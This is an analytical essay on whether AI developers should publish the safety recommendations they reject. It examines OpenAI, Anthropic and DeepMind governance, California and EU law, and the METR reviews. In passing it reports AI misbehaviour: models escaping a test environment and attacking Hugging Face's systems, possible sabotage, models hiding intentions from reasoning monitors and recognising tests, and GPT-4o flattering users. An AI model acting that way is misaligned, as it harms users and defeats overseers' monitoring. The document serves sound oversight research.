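# Publishing Rejected Safety Recommendations as an Accountability Mechanism for AI Developers

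## Who makes safety recommendations in an AI company, and who can reject them

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people and bring in outside groups to look for ways those models could cause serious harm. These people can generally give advice but not orders. A safety recommendation is a specific proposal to test, change, delay or stop something to reduce risk, made by someone who lacks the authority to order it. An executive or a board has that authority and may reject the recommendation. Some critics of the industry would like companies to publish these rejections with their reasons. Whether that would improve oversight of the companies depends first on who advises whom and who already learns of a rejection.

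In a hypothetical case, an evaluator finds three weeks before a release that the filter meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons catches a dangerous request made in one message but often misses the same request spread over twenty. She recommends that the company delay the release for a month, retrain the filter on long conversations and repeat the test. She is the reviewer, and the executive who sets the release date is the decision-maker.

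The executive can order everything she asked for or reject the recommendation outright. He can also accept it in part, by ordering the retraining but keeping the release date, which rejects the part that would have cost the company most. Or he can defer the decision until a month of usage data has come in. If that deadline passes and nobody has acted, the recommendation counts as rejected, since otherwise a company could turn down every proposal by never acting on it. Whatever he decides, his written response records the decision and his reasons, which might be that monitoring of whole accounts already catches the pattern within an hour. A public register would list each recommendation with the response to it and its current status.

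A company can accept only part of a recommendation. If its evaluator advised it to retrain a filter and delay release, the company could retrain the filter, release on schedule, and still truthfully report that it had acted on the advice.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Conceptualizing Accountability* (Schedler, 1999) had earlier divided accountability into answerability, the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and enforcement, the power to punish or reverse the decision. One often exists without the other. A board that can overturn a release but never hears of the evaluator's objection has enforcement without answerability. A newspaper reader who learns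 of the objection a year later has neither, because nobody owes that reader a reply. Publication reaches a very large audience, but it produces answerability only where someone in that audience can press for an answer.

### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, gives a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company the job of recommending the level and type of safeguards that a powerful model needs before release. The framework states that "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

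Appendix B of the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person whom the chief executive designates. The committee can call for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse decisions. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the Group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. The Group and leadership therefore always know when a recommendation is rejected. The committee can find out by reviewing the decision, and an employee could infer it by comparing the recommendation with what the company then did. OpenAI also undertakes to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but a company can explain at length why it went ahead without disclosing that it overruled an adviser.

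The committee could also miss recommendations made below the Group. The hypothetical evaluator's finding would reach leadership as part of the Group's own recommendation. If the Group left out the one-month delay, leadership would never reject it, and the committee would have no rejection to review.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. On the day the new document was published, OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. In the newer document, OpenAI commits to recording a justification for accepting whatever risk remains in a model, informed by the Safety Advisory Group and by outside experts "as available and appropriate". It "may" consult outsiders but does not have to. The justification can take account of a recommendation without mentioning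 that OpenAI went against it. OpenAI must take any material change to the governance framework to the board committee and publish it within 30 days, with the justification for the change, but it has not promised to explain publicly why it goes against its advisers.

Two developments since then affect the lower end of this chain, and the first concerns the people who write the recommendations. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity,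 for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber, so they disagree more about the word "disbanded" than about the arrangement. Constantin concluded that no single team has the whole picture any longer. If that is right, the formal route from the Safety Advisory Group upwards is intact, but fewer recommendations now cut across subjects, such as a proposal to delay a model because several moderate risks add up.

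The second development is a new set of checkpoints. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

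Each additional checkpoint is another point at which someone can recommend delay and be refused. Some checkpoints come before public release, such as the one for internal deployment, which gives a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this step a large change in risk. Yet the company publishes its test results in a system card only when it releases the model publicly, so there is no separate public document to record a refusal at the earlier checkpoint.

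The reviews draw on the engineering concept of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and feedback. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them. Even a rigorous safety case can leave out rejected advice, because it is the developer's argument for proceeding, and an evaluator's argument for waiting is a separate document.

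OpenAI's safety advisers can decide some disputes about disclosure, rather than only advise. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, also from September, sets out how OpenAI will disclose cases in which its models behaved in unintended or worrying ways, and the company released six reports of such cases with it. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements among staff about whether to publish. This gives a body outside the product line authority over what OpenAI discloses about its models, but the arrangement does not cover executives' decisions to reject advice.

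Outside assessors have also recently gained more access to AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on the company's premises. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. An assessor who is allowed to publish can make a recommendation public without waiting for OpenAI, and readers can then see whether the company followed it, though they would still not have the company's reasons.

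### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to build and deploy them. Staff with the relevant expertise write the draft. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

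Afterwards they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of the board. This is a strength of the policy because the overseers receive the comments themselves without having to know they exist and ask for them.

The board and Trust receive the comments but no explanation of what happened to each one, and the policy does not require the two executives to respond to the feedback. Staff may use the comments to improve the report, so accepted suggestions can appear in the final text. A trustee who wants to know what the executives rejected has to compare the comments with the final report and look for what is missing. At least 200 other employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions, but the policy does not provide for either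 group to receive the feedback.

Anthropic's executives cannot decide alone to go ahead if a major role in the decision is played by what the company calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to a danger that other developers' models already create. In that case, the board and the Trust, which receive the feedback, must both explicitly approve the report, so either can veto the decision.

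Outside reviewers can speak more publicly than employees. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, the reviewers see the risk report with only the redactions needed to comply with legal prohibitions or protect legal rights. In their own report, they must state whether they disagree with any key claim and why, and recommend ways to reduce the risks further. Anthropic asks them to make this report public, so their recommendations are public from the start, whether or not the company likes them. Apart from requiring them to protect confidential information, Anthropic does not restrict what they publish, including complaints about its conduct during the review.

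Anthropic must commission these reviews only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits too much for an outside researcher to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, which may be private. Anthropic added this power in April 2026, along with the Trust's right to approve the choice of reviewers. In other cases, Anthropic describes public external review as a practice it is working toward.

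Timing limits the reviews further. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and the company asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their determination, so for now the natural time to act on an outside recommendation is the next report, three to six months later. Anthropic says it will try to hold the whole outside review before the board's and the Trust's, and may later require this.

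Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not oblige the company to answer recommendations in public. The closest requirement is that each risk report look back at earlier ones and discuss noteworthy changes in safety practice, certain internal deployments made between reports, and missed goals on the company's published safety roadmap. A recommendation that Anthropic never adopted changes no practice, so the report doesn't have to discuss it. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company must investigate, document its findings and update the board every quarter. But an executive who reads good advice and rejects it has followed the procedure, so the evaluator who gave the advice has no breach to report. The annual third-party review would not catch the rejection either, because it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether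 its decisions were sound.

### Google DeepMind

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, staff design safeguards and write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release. The framework listed three councils that could review the case: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A September 2025 revision extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments.

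On paper, this gives reviewers more power than they have at OpenAI, because a council that finds a safety case inadequate blocks the release rather than only recommending against it. The staff who bring findings to a council can still have their advice rejected. The 2025 framework does not require Google DeepMind to tell the public when this happens, and the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities only if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

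### What the law requires

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering rejected safety recommendations. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sends a report on each of its most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside input informed the decision. The company also submits any available reports by independent evaluators, from which an official could learn that an evaluator had urged delay. The public receives at most a summary, and the Code does not specifically require companies to report recommendations they declined, so they can leave out internal advice altogether. The Commission can request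 further documents under the AI Act, which makes companies answerable to it, but only if it suspects there is something to ask about.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. None of these filings has to list advice that the company rejected. The closest the law comes to requiring a written response is in its whistleblower protections. A large developer must run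 an anonymous channel for employees who believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, and must give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's actions. The company's officers and directors receive these disclosures and responses each quarter. An evaluator whose advice was rejected could use the channel if she thought the danger was that serious, but the company would only have to share its response with her and its officers and directors.

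New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's model. It requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but like California's law, it does not cover rejected recommendations. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

A dispute over SB 53 shows how a rule requiring publication of rejected recommendations might bind a company. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had committed to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of human control. According to Forlini, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assigned no tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and points to its system cards and safety frameworks. The watchdog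 could make the complaint only because the commitment was public and anyone could check for the tiers. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has answered a recommendation if they don't know the recommendation exists. But SB 53 requires developers to follow the rules they write for themselves, so a developer whose framework promised to publish each rejected recommendation, with the reasons for rejecting it, would have to do so or risk a penalty. Developers decide whether to make such a promise. As Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." When it released its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI published some outside advice that it had declined, although no law required it to.

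## What AI developers have disclosed about advice they rejected

### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI cannot restrict or withdraw downloaded copies, as it can with models on its own servers, and someone with a copy can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It then tested whether the resulting model reached "High" capability, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not.

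OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check this method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They read an early draft of the research paper, received unpublished details of the training data and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI reported the outcome in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document it published with the models. It acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had labelled high urgency. In an appendix, OpenAI described the changes and gave its reasons for rejecting the other three high-urgency recommendations. It did not describe the eight less urgent recommendations it rejected.

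One of the three was to use "best-of-N" scaffolding in every test. The model attempts a task many times and the software around it keeps the best attempt, which can reveal abilities that a single attempt misses. OpenAI replied that it had partly run such experiments elsewhere and expected limited gains from repeating all the tests. This is the least informative of its reasons. OpenAI did not say how much the technique had helped in those experiments. The experiments listed in the appendix covered cybersecurity, but the model was most capable in biology. OpenAI also warned in its discussion of the cybersecurity results that additional scaffolding "could substantially increase observed performance". Readers cannot tell why it expected only limited gains when it answered the reviewers.

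OpenAI also rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the tests that help decide whether a model reaches High. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and the reason given for dropping it was that it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique safety signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. This is a better reason, because a biosecurity expert can dispute whether the other tests cover the same skill. But OpenAI did not mention that its earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, as METR pointed out in its own account of the review. A test that models fail can keep them below the High threshold, so keeping ProtocolQA may have made gpt-oss easier to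 release. However, gpt-oss also scored below the expert threshold on a newer troubleshooting test, so the conclusion that it was below High did not depend on ProtocolQA alone.

The last of the three recommendations was to measure how much an open model adds to what a malicious user can already get from closed models, which stay on their developers' servers and refuse some requests. Each refusal by a closed model would count as a zero, and OpenAI would then see how far an open model could fill the gaps. OpenAI replied that closed models had not refused the harmless stand-in questions in most of its tests, so the comparison would show little about truly malicious tasks. This reason is the most informative, because outsiders could check it by putting the public test questions to closed models. OpenAI named one exception, the questions written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Closed models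 did refuse some of those, so the comparison might have been useful there, but OpenAI did not explain why it hadn't run the comparison on those questions alone.

OpenAI's longest reply is about 40 words, but the replies still let a specialist see what kind of argument the company relied on and what to ask next. Publishing them took the company very little effort, and none disclosed anything that would help an attacker.

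### METR's account of the same review

METR says that it submitted 17 recommendations and classified 6 of them as high urgency. These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. If the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, 12 of them high urgency, then SecureBio and Kang made five between them, and six of those five would have to be high urgency, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, or counted one as urgent if any reviewer had labelled it so. It did not explain its method or give separate figures for each reviewer.

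The two organisations also differ on how many of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR wrote that OpenAI had indicated in the model card that it incorporated 9. The published card does not give that figure, and its only 9 is the number of high-urgency recommendations adopted from all the reviewers combined. METR's own table shows 8 adopted: five of seven recommendations on elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do), two of six for additional tests, and one of three requests for information. The table lists the single safeguard that METR suggested as not adopted.

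The most likely source of the difference between 9 and 8 is a recommendation that METR considered highly urgent. METR had asked OpenAI to set clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High, and to justify them. OpenAI listed this among the recommendations it had implemented and wrote that it had "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR classified it as only partially addressed. OpenAI had explained why it used ProtocolQA, but for the overall decision it described a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

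The difference of one in a count of 17 matters because an outsider cannot tell whether a model has crossed an unclear threshold, and the conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High was central to OpenAI's case for releasing it. Anyone who read only OpenAI's card would think the company had accepted this recommendation in full.

METR was sometimes generous in deciding which recommendations counted as implemented. It had asked for plots showing how performance in biology and cybersecurity rises as the model gets more attempts. OpenAI wrote that it had added them for both. METR found them for only one test in the published paper and still counted the recommendation as implemented. A public register with only two entries, accepted and rejected, would hide cases like this.

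A nondisclosure agreement required METR to send its account to OpenAI for review and approval before publishing it. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but it made one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier version, because OpenAI considers the content of unreleased drafts confidential. Readers know about the edit only because METR disclosed it. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, the one high-urgency recommendation that METR did not consider fully implemented.

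METR also reports that OpenAI told it which recommendations it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others. So OpenAI had already answered the less urgent recommendations it left out of the card, at least those from METR. To publish these answers, it would have had to check them for sensitive details but not write them from scratch. METR did not publish the answers either. By METR's figures, OpenAI did not implement eight of METR's less urgent recommendations, and the public knows only roughly what type they were.

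The terms of the review also limited which recommendations OpenAI could be seen to reject. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation was in scope if it would improve elicitation or add tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited recommendations on safeguards. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the models. The hypothetical evaluator's proposal for a month's delay to retrain a filter would have been out of scope both because it would take too long and because it concerned a safeguard. OpenAI rejected half of the recommendations. Because the scope was limited, readers cannot infer from the list that the reviewers were content with the release.

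### Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released two reviews with it, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. It published the criticism in full but answered little of it directly, whereas OpenAI had answered a few recommendations and left METR to publish its own account.

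METR began reviewing a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in August and finished in late October. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic addressed many of these by revising its report, and the published version, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. The public can see that the number fell, but not what most of the removed issues were.

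METR describes one correction in detail. Models like Claude Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relies partly on this text to catch a model that is planning something harmful. Training that penalises a model for what it writes there may teach it to hide bad reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This correction did not require a public register, because METR had enough access to ask a precise question and Anthropic was willing to check its answer.

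The three significant issues that remained all concerned how much Anthropic could infer from its evidence. METR thought Claude Opus 4 might hide bad intentions without having to reason about it in writing. It also thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, and that Anthropic had understated how much this could undermine the tests. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, mainly interfering with safety research and poisoning training data. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model was not very capable.

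Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wrote that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews, though they largely agreed with them. They added that more discussion might have resolved some disagreements and that they preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus. They pointed to an appendix for some of the possible improvements. There, Anthropic (2025) lists ten projects that would make it more confident that the risk is low, such as automatic monitoring of most internal use of its models. It does not attribute any of the ten to a reviewer or say which concerns its authors rejected. A reader has to match the two documents by subject:

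| Criticism or recommendation from METR | Closest project in Anthropic's list |
|---|---|
| The model may recognise tests | A filter to screen out unrealistic test material |
| The model may hide intentions without writing them down | Better tests of whether written reasoning is faithful |
| Anthropic does not explain how hard it would be to poison training data | Checks and audit trails for some training data, but no estimate of the difficulty |
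| Consider removing discussions of scheming from the data used in early training | None |
| Make more predictions in advance about model performance | None |

The last two rows do not prove that Anthropic rejected those ideas. It may have been studying them or thought them too minor to mention. If it had good reasons to decline them, it could have given each reason in a sentence, as OpenAI did.

The list contains useful admissions. Anthropic estimated that monitoring most internal use, and being able to interrupt the model in rare cases, could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. It also admitted that many of its test prompts contain signs that they are not real. Outsiders can use the next report to follow up on statements like these.

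But the reviewers had little chance to influence a decision. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 months earlier, and it wrote the report as practice for duties its policy did not yet impose. Its edits after the reviews mostly clarified the situation as it had been in the summer and did not add safeguards. Bowman and colleagues credit the exercise with later changes to how Anthropic trains its models, which were intended to make the models' written reasoning easier to trust. METR had recommended reducing pressure on that reasoning, so readers can trace these changes to its advice.

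Anthropic also had control over what METR published, though it seems to have used that control lightly. METR sent the company the review before publication, and Anthropic asked for no changes. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. It tried to verify the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication.

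### METR's reviews in 2026

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and its main disagreement was again about a model's ability to recognise tests. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some mildly misaligned behaviour, so METR suspected that more of the same kind remained undetected. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone who compares the two reviews can see that Anthropic had not resolved the concern about tests that METR raised five months earlier, but a register could have shown this at a glance.

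METR recorded what Anthropic changed by publishing two reviews, with an appendix on the differences. One review covered the report as METR first received it, and the other covered a revised version. METR did the same with its next review, where the differences were small.

That review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that AI could automate research and development. AI that could do the work of AI researchers might advance the technology faster than companies or governments could manage. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even its entry-level researchers. The company based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

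METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic had also told employees that the survey was a main input for ruling out the capability, which might have biased them towards reassuring answers. METR had found in its own experiments with software developers that people often misjudge how AI affects their work.

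METR objected to the argument as well as the survey. It said Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without showing that automation would reach those fields later. Anthropic also considered only full automation, and METR argued that progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

METR nonetheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on evidence from outside the section, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field in months of public use. If it had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A bare list of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss this distinction. Even when a company's conclusion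 is right, an overseer needs to know whether its reasoning can be trusted in future.

The original review, which METR (2026) recommends reading first, also corrects Anthropic's report that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had initially given answers that implied a greater chance of replacement, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify before reporting the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

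METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and both final versions on 27 April. In the updated version, METR removed only two issues, because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to the description of the improvements in tools. Anthropic could not easily redo a survey from February or produce a new argument about biology in a few weeks, so these edits show what it could correct quickly rather than everything it accepted. Still, Anthropic agreed to fix its description of the evidence, whereas METR's main complaint was that the evidence was weak.

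During this pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it allowed publication without redactions. It had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### What changed by August 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, was the first real chance to see whether it had followed METR's advice on automated research. The commentator thezvi (2026) describes two relevant additions in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One is CoBench, which tests how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The other is a set of checks on whether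 AI is speeding up work in other fields, such as robotics, biotechnology and semiconductors.

Both additions address METR's objections. CoBench gives Anthropic a measure that doesn't depend on employees' guesses, and the checks on other fields begin to test its assumption that AI research gives an early warning. Some of the evidence is still thin; according to thezvi, Anthropic's estimate that AI had accelerated robotics research by about 10% came from one interviewee. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the additions but doesn't prove it. Anthropic needed a new test anyway because models had outgrown its best task-based ones, which also made it less confident in keeping its rating for automated research at "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. A point-by-point response to METR's recommendations would have shown whether they prompted the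 additions.

Anthropic changed two of its February ratings for its own reasons. METR had questioned the reliability of the tests behind such ratings since 2025. But when Anthropic raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", it cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

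Anthropic also revised its February rating for one category of chemical and biological weapons risk, again from "very low" to "low". Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. METR's review exposed weak reasoning in the section of the February report it covered, but it did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where this more concrete failure lay. A list of rejected recommendations would not have revealed the failure either, because Anthropic had not yet noticed it when it published the February rating.

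Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August edition when thezvi wrote about it. Without one, the public has no new list of criticisms to compare with Anthropic's next report.

### A joint assessment of four companies

METR tried a different arrangement in February and March 2026, when it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

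The companies had no right to approve the public report, which is an improvement on the terms METR had accepted for gpt-oss. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a notice and made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR acknowledged that a company could leave without any public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this publicly only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

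METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This is understandable, since METR depends on voluntary access. But METR would naturally put advice for a single company in the private report, so the public would not learn whether the company had rejected it. Companies can also leave silently, so one that withdrew after a bad private report would look the same as one that had never taken part.

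### Warnings that surfaced afterwards

Some rejected warnings have become public only after something went wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May the company disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its standard tests had looked good, and a trial with a small number of users had suggested that they liked the update. OpenAI said it had made "the wrong call" by relying on those results over the testers' impressions.

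OpenAI was unusually frank about its decision to override reviewers. It disclosed what the testers had felt, what evidence it had preferred and why. It also committed to letting such impressions block future releases, even when its measurements looked good. But the testers had not specifically named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI did not report that they had formally proposed a delay. A register limited to written recommendations might therefore have missed their warning. OpenAI also had little choice about discussing the failure, since millions of users could see it.

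In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. After the attack, it said the activity had not met its standard for contacting the police, which requires a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

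Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. OpenAI also had a serious reason for caution, because a company that reports users too readily will send police to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting. Publishing details of a private person's conversations in June 2025 would have been improper, but OpenAI could have disclosed, without identifying anyone, the standard it applied and the number of times its leaders had overruled staff who wanted to contact the police. After the Journal's report, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules and would have reported the account under the new ones.

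## The case for publishing rejections with reasons

The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI's leaders had overruled staff about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. The report came eight months after the decision, when eight people were already dead. Supporters of publication want companies to disclose such decisions routinely, with their reasons. Their case depends on claims, some stronger than others, about what outsiders can learn from a rejection and how a company would behave if it had to disclose one.

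### What a rejection tells outsiders

Accepted advice is a poor basis for judging how a company handles safety, because companies have good reason to announce it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, encourages them to announce good actions, partly so that they get credit and other companies follow. This is sensible, but it fills the public record with accepted advice. Suppose two companies each announce ten safeguards that their reviewers suggested. Their announcements would look the same even if one company had also rejected two requests for extra documentation and the other had rejected two requests to delay a release.

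Rejections reveal more about a company's process than about the danger of its models. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's employee survey by examining the survey itself. Test results are more useful for judging a model, though they can also leave outsiders uncertain. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published biology tests and could not tell whether its model o1-preview met the company's definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. If a reviewer had raised this before the release, OpenAI's answer would have shown whether it had better evidence or was going ahead without it.

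Supporters also argue that rejections show where safety conflicted with something else the company wanted. Companies readily accept advice that takes little effort to follow, such as adding a plot to a paper, so their priorities are easier to see when they refuse to postpone a launch. But many rejections involve no such conflict. Sometimes the reviewers are wrong, and sometimes the company gives a safety reason, as OpenAI did when it said it kept ProtocolQA because the test gave a unique safety signal.

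A reader therefore needs the reason to interpret the rejection. In the hypothetical filter case, the executive's technical reason is that account monitoring already catches the pattern, which the evaluator can test. If he wrote instead that a delay would miss the launch date, he would be admitting to a conflict between safety and revenue. Few executives will volunteer that, so a register would probably understate such conflicts. The entries most worth investigating would be those where the technical reason looks weak.

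Having to give a reason may also improve the decision, because an executive who must defend a refusal has to check whether the defence is true. Anthropic corrected its account of how it trained Claude Opus 4 after METR pressed for details, but METR asked in private, so the example supports giving reasons more than publishing them. The benefit depends on the executive writing the reason before deciding, when he can still change his mind. A communications team that writes it six weeks later can only justify what he did. Safety boards and inspectors general, whose recommendations often require an answer, provide better evidence of how much having to give reasons changes decisions.

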